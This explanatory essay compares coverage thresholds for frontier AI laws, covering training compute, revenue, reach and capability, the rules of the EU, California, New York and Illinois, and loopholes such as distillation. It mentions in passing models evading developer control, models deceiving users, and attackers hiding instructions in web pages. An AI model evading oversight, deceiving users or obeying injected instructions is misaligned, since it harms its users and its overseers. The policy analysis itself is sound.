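# Choosing which AI developers a regulation should cover: user reach, financial size and capability as criteria

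## What a coverage threshold is and what a good one must do

A coverage threshold is the test in a law that determines which companies or models the law's duties apply to. Such tests are common outside AI. In the United States, a business with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue is exempt from record-keeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act, and a bank with $250 billion or more in assets comes under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, uses both examples and reduces them to a common form, in which the law compares a quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it.

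People disagree about which quantity a threshold for AI developers should measure. The European Union and three American states have laws on the developers of the most advanced models. All four base their thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model, and the three states add the developer's revenue as a second test. The other candidates are the number of people who use a developer's models, the company's market value, its research budget, and what its models can demonstrably do.

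A law on advanced AI needs a coverage threshold because neither "advanced" nor "frontier" has a settled meaning. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that vague scope leads some companies to comply with duties that do not apply to them and others to break the law unintentionally, while the public pays for more litigation over who is covered. A threshold also helps keep duties proportionate. Risk assessments, audits and incident reports take money and staff, and a legislature that wants them from the few developers with the most capable models will usually not want them from a two-person start-up or a university. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for example, exempts accredited colleges in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models.

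### Training compute, foundation models and frontier models

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers in many small steps, over a large body of data, until the outputs improve. Each step consists of simple arithmetic operations, and the total number of operations in training is called the training compute. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations (a floating-point number is the computer's version of a number with a decimal point). FLOP is easily confused with FLOPS, operations per second, which measures a machine's speed. According to the German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, this mistake appears even in official documents.

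Thresholds in AI law are written as powers of ten, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. A processor that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, while a hundred thousand of them running together without a pause would need about twelve days. Few organisations can pay for that, so training compute is a rough measure of a developer's financial resources as well as of the number of operations used in training.

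California, New York and Illinois define a foundation model in the same words, as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. This includes the model behind a chatbot that also writes software and summarises contracts, but not a spam filter. The EU calls much the same thing a "general-purpose AI model".

In ordinary use, "frontier models" means the most capable foundation models at the time, and the list changes every few months. The state laws use a fixed number instead. New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), which matches California's wording, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and whatever the developer adds afterwards, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning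 (training that rewards good outputs).

A frontier developer is a company or other legal person that has trained, or begun to train, such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that building on somebody else's model does not make a company a frontier developer in New York. This is true even if the company has millions of customers.

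### Two ways to draw the line wrongly

The state laws target catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

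Nobody can measure that risk directly by examining a model or a balance sheet, so a law needs a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* treats training compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

Suppose a law required every company with more than 10,000 employees that works with AI models to write a plan against biological weapons. A supermarket chain trying out a model to forecast milk sales would have to write one, even though it poses little of the risk. This is called over-inclusion. The law would also miss a 200-person laboratory that trains one of the most capable models in the world. Missing a company that does pose the risk is called under-inclusion. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small organisation can build a hugely influential model,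 and they add that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by conventional measures such as head count.

Over-inclusion and under-inclusion cause different harms. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado calls over-inclusion a compliance tax on harmless developers and argues that it also weakens an exceptional regime by applying it to ordinary systems. Under-inclusion leaves a dangerous system outside the only rules written for it. Because risk varies continuously and a threshold is a sharp line, every threshold makes some errors of both kinds, and a legislature has to decide which kind it would rather accept.

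California's legislature was fairly open about wanting to spare smaller companies. The findings at the start of its 2025 act, SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), list "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as one aim. In a later finding, the legislature acknowledges that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation. Waiting is a gamble that depends on the state's ability to recognize when that legislation is needed.

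### Four families of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues sort possible thresholds into four groups by what the quantity describes, and give a parallel for each from older regulation.

*Properties of the developer* describe the company as a whole. One example is its number of employees: American workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. Other examples are annual revenue, market capitalisation (a listed company's share price multiplied by its number of shares) and private valuation (an unlisted company's value, based on what investors last paid for a stake in it).

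*Properties of cost* describe the resources that went into one model: computation, money, data and energy. They include training compute and the $100 million training-cost test in SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The Clean Air Act has a similar threshold, requiring a permit for any plant that could emit more than a set tonnage of pollutants in a year. Research spending falls on the border between cost and developer properties, because it measures resources spent by the whole company in a year rather than on a single training run.

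*Properties of the model*, such as demonstrated capability, concern what the finished product can do. A law could cover any model that scores above a set level on a test of its ability to find software vulnerabilities, much as a consumer-safety law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, measured in a laboratory.

*Properties of impact* concern what happens once the model is in use. One is deployment reach, which is how many people or businesses use a developer's models. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a similar measure for online platforms, putting heavier duties on those with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU. Bommasani and colleagues add that the kind of use matters as well as the amount. A model that helps decide who gets a job or a welfare payment has effects that a count of users does not capture.

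They advise starting from the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can use head count or revenue. One that fears the misuse of particular abilities should test for those abilities, and one that worries about large-scale disruption should look at impact. On that basis, they had doubts about both of the measures that American states have since adopted. They considered generic developer-level thresholds undesirable for AI, and they thought training compute should serve at most as an initial filter to select developers for closer examination. Capability and impact seemed to them more promising for safety policy, but neither was ready to use, because there was no agreement on which evaluations to trust, and the developer of an open model, whose weights anyone can download, may not know who is using it.

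Three months later California enacted a law based on both compute and revenue, which answers part of the criticism. Revenue matters only for a company that has already passed the compute test, so the supermarket chain stays out however much it sells. But if the small laboratory trains a very capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations, it has no duties as a frontier developer, and if it goes above that number on modest revenue, it has only the lighter ones.

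### Six qualities of a good threshold

A criterion, whether it measures user reach, financial size or capability, is better the more fully it meets six conditions: it tracks the risk, it can be known before harm occurs, outsiders can check it, it is hard to evade, it is easy to apply, and it stays valid as technology changes.

Tracking the risk is the most important requirement because the others matter little without it. For example, the number of office buildings a company has is easy to count and hard to hide, but it has almost nothing to do with the risk of biological weapons. The more layers of proxy there are between the measure and the harm, the more the two can diverge.

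How early a developer needs to know that it is covered depends on the duty. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and usually does so for its own budget. Capability test results exist only once the model is trained, and user numbers only after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a law can hardly expect a developer to follow rules on training data if it finds out only after the model is on the market that the rules apply to it. Capability test results can be available in time for a duty that applies at release but too late for one that applies to training.

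Outside checking matters because a company that alone decides whether a law applies to it may decide that it does not. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York, where letting companies decide this for themselves led to what researchers called null compliance. Some criteria are much easier for outsiders to check than others. Other laboratories can repeat a capability test if they have access to the model. The operator of a data centre can see roughly how much computation a customer uses, though the public cannot. The size of a training data set may be visible only to the developer.

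A company can report its figures honestly and still evade a threshold by arranging its affairs to stay under it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* connects this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The state definitions make this kind of evasion harder in two ways. They count affiliates' revenue, so a rich parent company gains nothing by placing its AI work in a subsidiary with few sales. They also count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by stopping the first training run just below 10^26 operations and calling the rest something else.

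A good threshold should take little money or effort for the regulator and the company to apply, which depends largely on whether people agree on how to measure it. The main definition in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (since rescinded) relied on "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", which competent experts could disagree about. Its interim test was 10^26 operations, which a developer's engineers could calculate from their own records.

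Thresholds in this field have a poor record on the last quality, staying valid. American export controls of the 1990s and early 2000s defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could in theory perform each second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration revised it repeatedly. The measure itself eventually became obsolete, and *Legal Considerations* judges that the controls were ineffective at best for several years. Compute thresholds could become outdated in a similar way as developers get more capability from each operation.

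These qualities often conflict. The measures most closely tied to the harm (capability, and for some harms reach) tend to become available late and to be open to dispute, while those that are available early and easy to obtain are less directly related to it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that no single metric will serve every purpose.

California's statute requires the California Department of Technology to assess the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, with first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. The department must take five considerations into account. Three correspond closely to qualities above: whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to it, how simple the determination is, and whether parties other than the developer can verify it. These are nearly the same as the three practical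 considerations in the California Report. The other two require the department to look at similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, aligning with a federal definition where that suits the act's purposes, and to hear from academics, industry, the open-source community and government.

The statute's list of five does not include evasion, and it addresses risk only indirectly, through the goal that the definitions reach models and developers "at the frontier" and, for the top tier, developers that are "well-resourced". Neither term refers to danger. A department that followed the list exactly could recommend a threshold that is early, simple and verifiable, and that tracks the frontier, but misses a hazardous model some distance behind it. The statute deals with changing technology by requiring a yearly assessment.

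### The rules in force

The table sets out the four enacted laws. Two of them, New York's and Illinois's, take effect only on January 1, 2027.

| Law | Basic test | Test for the heaviest duties | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | General-purpose AI model | "High-impact capabilities", presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | Applies since August 2, 2025; Commission can enforce since August 2, 2026 |
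| California SB 53 | Developer has trained, or begun training, a foundation model above 10^26 operations | Same, plus over $500 million in revenue with affiliates in the preceding calendar year | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Same as California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
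| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027; safety-framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |

The three states share the same text because New York and Illinois followed California. New York first defined its large developers by compute, then switched to California's revenue test in a 2026 amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois used the same template in July 2026 and added a compulsory independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives would write the 10^26 definition into federal law.

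Under these acts, a frontier developer's duties depend partly on its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers, those above the revenue line, must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments. In New York, only large frontier developers face the civil penalties for breaking these duties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The National Law Review describes the same arrangement in Illinois. So a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue has duties in both states but does not face those penalties for neglecting them.

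The EU's compute threshold of 10^25 is ten times lower than the American one. The American state laws exclude any developer with no model above their threshold and give developers above it no way to contest coverage. In the EU, crossing the threshold creates a presumption. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider may contest it with evidence about the model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of registered users. Capability and reach can therefore affect coverage under the EU rule, unlike under the state laws.

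The gap between the thresholds affects how actual models are classified. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an Austrian regulator's estimate of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3 405B, an open model from Meta. That is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half of California's, so the model is presumed to pose a systemic risk under the EU test but is not a frontier model under California's.

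The EU changed its AI Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time to meet other duties. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the change did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to enforce those obligations since August 2, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months and noted that the Commission had not committed to updating it, despite requests from experts and EU governments (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

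## Regulating the company or the model

California's two tests are a model's training compute and a company's revenue, but a law could use either kind of test alone. A model-level threshold imposes duties for any model that meets it, whoever the developer is. A company-level threshold imposes duties on any developer that meets it, and those duties can extend to all of the developer's AI work. Lawyers call this second approach entity-based regulation.

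Suppose a laboratory spends $3 billion a year on AI research and has $2 billion in revenue. It has trained a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations and a small one with 5 × 10^24. A start-up with few sales has trained a model identical to the small one.

| Rule | Laboratory's large model | Laboratory's small model | Start-up's identical small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only: more than 10^26 operations | Duties apply | No duties | No duties |
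| Company only: more than $1 billion a year on AI research | Duties apply | Duties apply | No duties |
| California SB 53 | Duties apply | The laboratory has duties, but need not report on this model | No duties |

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. At coding and mathematics, o1-mini outperformed many frontier models. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), it would almost certainly have fallen below the training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed that month.

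Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They propose applying a frontier AI law to large developers, using a measure such as annual research spending to identify them. They leave open how strict the law's duties should be.

### Model-level triggers date quickly

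The supporters of SB 1047 chose a threshold of 10^26 training operations to capture the generation of models after GPT-4, because they assumed that better models would need much larger training runs. But much of o1's improvement came from reinforcement learning and from inference compute, the computation a model uses each time it answers. Other leading developers soon adopted the method. The same model does better on many tasks when it uses more inference compute, which a count of training operations does not include.

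Training compute also became harder to define. When legislators first used such thresholds, the usual view was that about 99% of the computation went into pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that later stages accounted for 10 to 20%. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computation used to produce its artificial training data, and whether it should count a failed run that it restarted. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, so one could cover a model that the other does not.

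*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why the older approach suited regulators. Large pretraining runs needed scarce chips and energy, which governments could track, and the size of a run roughly predicted what the model could do.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025) defended compute thresholds in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, three months before the Carnegie paper appeared. They accept that any fixed number will become obsolete. But they point out that a model with more training compute still tends to perform better for a given amount of inference compute, so a threshold keeps much of its value if a competent body revises it regularly.

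Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that revision is enough. They argue that the body would have to settle the same technical questions each time, and that even an expertly maintained figure becomes a worse proxy as other methods drive more of the progress. They also argue that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and that legislators without technical training can follow the changes in companies. This seems right, but a fixed sum of money also becomes outdated. If the leaders keep spending more, it will eventually cover companies far behind them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators may have to change the trigger, and claim only that this will happen less often.

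### Risk also comes from how a developer works

Some dangers do not depend on the properties of any single model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might fail to vet a new employee, who then sabotages its safety systems. Or it might have two models that could each look acceptable alone but would be dangerous when used together, such as one that is very good at carrying out long tasks but knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a weaker one that has that knowledge.

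Ball and Ramakrishnan compare the choice between regulating the company and regulating the model to the way American law treats banks and drugs. They think AI developers are more like banks. The law regulates drugs mainly product by product, because a pill does not usually become more dangerous through something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. It regulates much of finance through the institution, because a bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

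Arnold and Bernardo argue that the features that justify separate treatment for foundation models belong to the models, not to their creators, who vary considerably. A company-level rule can also burden harmless work. If the laboratory in the example releases a small translation model, it may have to assess and document a product that a start-up could release without any paperwork. *More on SB 53*, a 2025 newsletter post, adds that economists generally dislike rules that impose different costs on companies doing the same thing, partly because a company may limit its growth to stay below the threshold.

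Ball and Ramakrishnan answer partly that no widely used model is safe in itself. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses depend on a system, an attacker who hides instructions for it in a web page could do great damage, even if the model has no catastrophic abilities. They also argue that a legislature could require a developer to report at regular intervals on any dangerous new capability in any of its models, and separately when it makes a decision likely to add substantial risk. Nobody would then have to decide whether a modified model counts as a new one, and a harmless translation model would add little work. However, the threshold does not guarantee this, because a legislature could just as easily require a long report on every model a covered company makes.

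### The relevant companies are few

Frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies that build them. A regulator with few technical staff could get to know that many companies well, and start-ups would have no new duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that California's law covers a similar number, five to eight companies. I would treat that estimate with some caution, because the same article says every current model is below 10^26 operations, whereas the Center for Data Innovation reports that xAI's Grok 3 passed that number in February 2025.

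A small company might build a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues used DeepSeek to make this point against company-level thresholds. Legal Dive reported that the governor raised a similar worry when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. But that bill used compute and training cost as its tests, so his objection applies to them as much as to company size. A specialised model trained cheaply by a small company would fall below all of these thresholds.

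Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "frontier", which Toner and Fist separated after a series of workshops in 2023. The word can refer to models at the cutting edge of what AI can do, or to models above some level of risk, however old they are. Ball and Ramakrishnan write about the first kind. They argue that the unfamiliar risks of cutting-edge models will need special rules even if dangerous abilities spread to weaker models. If only a manageable number of companies had those weaker models, a separate company-level law might work for them as well. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" if the abilities spread widely. Strict controls on possessing models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement, so they favour heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure.

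Once the developer of an open-weight model has published the weights, anyone can keep a copy. Seekr, an AI vendor, notes that after somebody has downloaded and modified a model on private machines, there is no single company that a regulator could order to withdraw it. A shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act would reach operators in the United States, but not copies already in circulation or services hosted abroad.

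A company-level rule can control a developer's decision to publish an open model, but little that happens afterward. If the developer's spending later falls below the threshold or it goes bankrupt, its duties end while copies of the model remain in use. A model-level rule is also hard to apply to existing copies, but it can require testing before release whatever the developer's size. Anthropic proposed mandatory safety testing of sufficiently powerful models in 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). *Responsibility follows control* suggests dividing responsibility instead: the developer answers for training and release, the business that builds a product answers for its permissions and deployment, and the user answers for deliberate misuse. This would cover more of an open model's life than either threshold, but mostly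 by assigning blame after harm has occurred.

### A company's spending is easier to establish than a model's danger

A law could avoid proxies by covering any model with a dangerous property, such as a strong tendency to deceive its users. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would make coverage depend on the hardest question in the field. Experts disagree about how to measure such properties, which will probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Developers would also have a reason not to look for dangers if finding one brought legal duties. Coverage based on a developer's annual spending would not depend on what its models turn out to do.

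Michelle Lopes Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation in 2026, nevertheless wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, develop a definition based on capabilities. The incentive problem would apply to her proposal unless someone other than the developer did the testing.

The case for using spending as a criterion is weaker than the case for compute. A developer knows roughly how much computation it has used, and Arnold and Bernardo observe that models usually differ so much that a company can tell which side of a compute threshold it is on. Bommasani and colleagues, by contrast, list monetary cost among the measures that are difficult to calibrate across developers. Michigan's House Bill 4668 nevertheless uses spending instead of compute, with floors of $100 million over the past year and $5 million for a single model, according to Reason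 Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

### Affiliates, joint ventures and outsourced training

A spending or revenue test works only if the law specifies which companies' money counts. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, and Toner and Fist, who were worried about creative accounting for compute, note that many people responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones. A developer could likewise divide its research spending among several subsidiaries.

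Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to counter this kind of evasion. Courts can disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners ("piercing the corporate veil"). Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies, labour law can treat nominally separate businesses as one employer, and banking regulators look for common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be especially obvious because there are so few developers.

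California's statute defines affiliates by control. In the text that AGORA reproduces, an affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. This includes parent companies, subsidiaries and sister companies, so a laboratory with no sales of its own can still be a large frontier developer.

The statute adds up a group's revenue in this way, but it does not expressly do the same for computation. The compute test counts only the computing power that a person has itself used or intends to use. If two sister companies each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to one model, the model passes 10^26, but on a literal reading neither company does. A court might well treat the companies as one under the doctrines that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, but the definition does not require it to.

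The act has no separate rule for joint ventures. If two companies set up a third to train a model, the new company is the developer, and a partner's revenue counts only if that partner controls it. The act does not define control. An 80% owner would almost certainly have it and a small investor probably would not, but it is debatable whether an equal partner would. The revenue of a large customer with no stake is even less likely to count. *More on SB 53* warns that revenue thresholds can favour big buyers who pay smaller, exempt companies to do the regulated work.

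### Companies that modify another developer's model

Most large businesses will license a model and adapt it, because training their own costs far more. *More on SB 53* interprets California's act as excluding these businesses, even those with more than $500 million in revenue. A reader's comment under the post disputes this, because the act counts the compute used in the original training run together with that used in later fine-tuning, so a business that adds a little training might be held responsible for the combined total. Glassman, in *California's SB 53*, describes the act more broadly still, as covering any company above that revenue threshold that trains, fine-tunes or deploys a frontier model.

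The statute's wording supports the newsletter's reading. It refers to computing power that "the person has used", and a bank that uses 10^23 operations to adapt another company's model has not used 10^26. Deploying a model does not by itself make a company a frontier developer. A business that used more than 10^26 operations of its own on a licensed model would find it much harder to argue that it was exempt.

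The original developer's position is less clear. It must publish a transparency report for new frontier models and for "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Before the bill passed, *More on SB 53* asked the legislature to add a sentence saying that changes by unrelated third parties do not trigger this duty, since the developer of an open model may never learn of them. The enacted reporting clause has no such sentence, but it applies when the developer itself deploys a model, so the original developer is unlikely to have to report on third parties' changes.

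Colorado took another approach in SB 205, a law on algorithmic discrimination. The law extended developers' obligations to anyone who intentionally and substantially modifies an AI system, according to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*. This suits a harm that a modifier can easily introduce, for example by retraining a hiring tool on biased records. For catastrophic risk, Arnold and Bernardo suggest that one set of paperwork could cover a family of similar models, but that rules against particular dangers might have to apply to derivative models too. Otherwise, developers could use derivatives to avoid the rules.

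### Why California's law uses both levels

In 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a company-level test to the bill's model-level one. It kept the compute threshold and added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to the definition of a large developer, to avoid over-burdening smaller companies. The final act raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. The compute test already excluded businesses that train no frontier models, so the revenue test only had to limit the expensive duties to developers that can pay for them.

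*More on SB 53* accepts the practical case, since compliance costs could otherwise protect established companies from new competitors. But it calls the result illogical, because a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is no safer when it comes from a small start-up. The objection is sound if the law's only aim is to reduce risk, but the legislature also wanted to limit the cost to small companies.

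The duties also cover both the company and its models. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes its internal governance and cybersecurity. By default, it must also send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These duties concern how the company works, while the transparency report covers one model at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard laws of this general kind, which have a partly model-based trigger and place duties on the company, as a sensible intermediate step.

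However, even the company-wide duties, including the framework, cover only frontier models. The act defines "model weight" as a parameter in a frontier model, so the required security practices need not protect a small model's weights. The act encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving their other foundation models. A company with many duties can therefore release a model like o1-mini that almost none of them cover. New York's original act partly closed this gap by covering distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, but the Center for Data Innovation notes that the state removed that provision in March 2026 when it adopted California's wording.

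## Training compute as the existing test

After New York dropped its rule on distilled models, the number of training operations became the only measurement of a model used in any of the three state laws. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, gave the original defence of this kind of test, arguing that compute was the most suitable metric then available for finding models that deserve a regulator's attention. They also called it "a very crude proxy for risk" and wanted laws to use it only as a first filter.

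### Why legislators chose compute

The argument starts from scaling laws, the observed relationships between the computation used to train a model and the errors it makes in predicting text. As developers add computation, data and parameters, the error falls along a fairly smooth curve. Practical abilities also improve, but less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. More capable models tend to bring greater risk, because they are more useful to criminals and more people come to depend on them.

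A developer can estimate compute before training, so a law can require it to protect the weights from theft while training is still going on. But the notice may be short. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, estimates that a developer would typically be sure of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the main run begins.

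Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to manipulate. A developer that uses less compute with the same method gets a worse model, whereas it could lower its score on a particular test without changing the model much. The compute figure can also be checked through a cloud company without revealing the model's design.

Finally, a compute threshold spares small organisations because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million. They assume a low rental rate for the processors and leave out staff and earlier experiments. Even so, a well-funded start-up could afford $7 million, so the American threshold of 10^26 protects small companies much better than the European threshold of 10^25.

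Compute would serve as a first filter, determining which developers must notify the regulator and test their models. The test results would then determine which safeguards a model needs. Heim and Koessler accept some precautions based on compute alone, provided that a developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. They found the EU's AI Act mostly in line with this advice. The later state laws, which allow no challenge to coverage, follow it less closely.

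### A calculation on either side of 10^25

Engineers estimate the computation in a training run with a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token (a word or part of a word), training uses about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the model.

Training a model with 72 billion parameters on 23 trillion tokens takes 6 × (72 × 10^9) × (23 × 10^12), or about 9.9 × 10^24, operations. Training it on 24 trillion tokens, 4% more data, takes about 1.04 × 10^25. The two resulting models would probably be hard to tell apart, but only the second exceeds the EU threshold. Some real models are also close to the threshold. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that training took 7.9 × 10^24 operations for Qwen-2.5 72B and 1.1 × 10^25 for Pangu Ultra.

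A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of processors by their speed and running time. One Nvidia A100 at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so performing 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 of them. In practice, processors achieve perhaps 20 to 60% of full speed, which raises the number to between about 90,000 and 260,000. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates, because a large difference between them would suggest a mistake or a false declaration.

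The formula describes one training run of a model that uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the calculation for those models should count only the active ones. The formula leaves out the extra computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text. It also leaves out abandoned runs, the production of artificial training data, the trial answers that a model generates during reinforcement learning, and all use after release. These omissions can decide whether a model exceeds a threshold. For example, EU law counts later training, so fine-tuning with 1% of the original run's compute would take the 23-trillion-token model over 10^25 operations.

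### Better algorithms need less compute

Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites estimates that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. Over three years, that compounds to a factor of about 6 at the slow rate and 150 at the fast one. An ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in 2026 at the slow rate, and less than 10^24 at the fast rate, which is below even the European threshold.

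Two developers can also get very different results from similar amounts of computation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that it did not perform markedly better in assessments than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked the other companies' improved methods. CERRE (2025) criticises the EU's one-dimensional thresholds as a move away from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how a product works.

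Heim and Koessler reply that better algorithms are ordinary progress, not evasion, and expect them to weaken the measure gradually. A regulator could lower the compute threshold to keep up. But Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, a change the EU is still debating. They would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than adjust the threshold to track a fixed level of ability as it takes less compute to reach. This is easier to administer, and it makes sense if the main danger comes from abilities nobody has seen before. It does little about a known dangerous ability that developers can now reproduce with much less compute.

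### Distillation copies ability cheaply

A distilled model, or student, learns from the outputs of a stronger model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that reusing a model in this and similar ways can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten. At that upper end, a student trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the American threshold, could match a model trained with 5 × 10^26.

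DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that the true cost was much greater because this figure excludes the cost of R1, V3's teacher model. R1 alone may not explain a large difference. Epoch AI treats R1 as a further-trained version of V3, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this later training took only about 20% of R1's computation. Still, the case illustrates how low a reported figure can be when a developer counts only the last stage of a project.

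New York's legislature tried to address distillation directly. According to A&O Shearman, the RAISE Act originally defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one produced by distilling such a model. Alston & Bird reports that the distillation clause applied only if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million in compute. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million would buy about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the clause could have covered a model made with roughly one-fourteenth of the operations in the main threshold.

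The amendments that removed this clause also removed the cost test, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The governor's stated reason was general: in her memorandum on the original bill, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

The loss is limited because the original act applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computation for frontier models. It would have covered a small model that a leading laboratory distilled from its own large one. Neither version of the act covers the harder case of a start-up that spent $6 million distilling a competitor's model.

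### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning then used a tiny share of the total and downstream companies repeated it too often for anyone to keep measuring it. Heim and Koessler knew that improvements made after pretraining could raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but they expected capability tests at the second stage to detect these gains.

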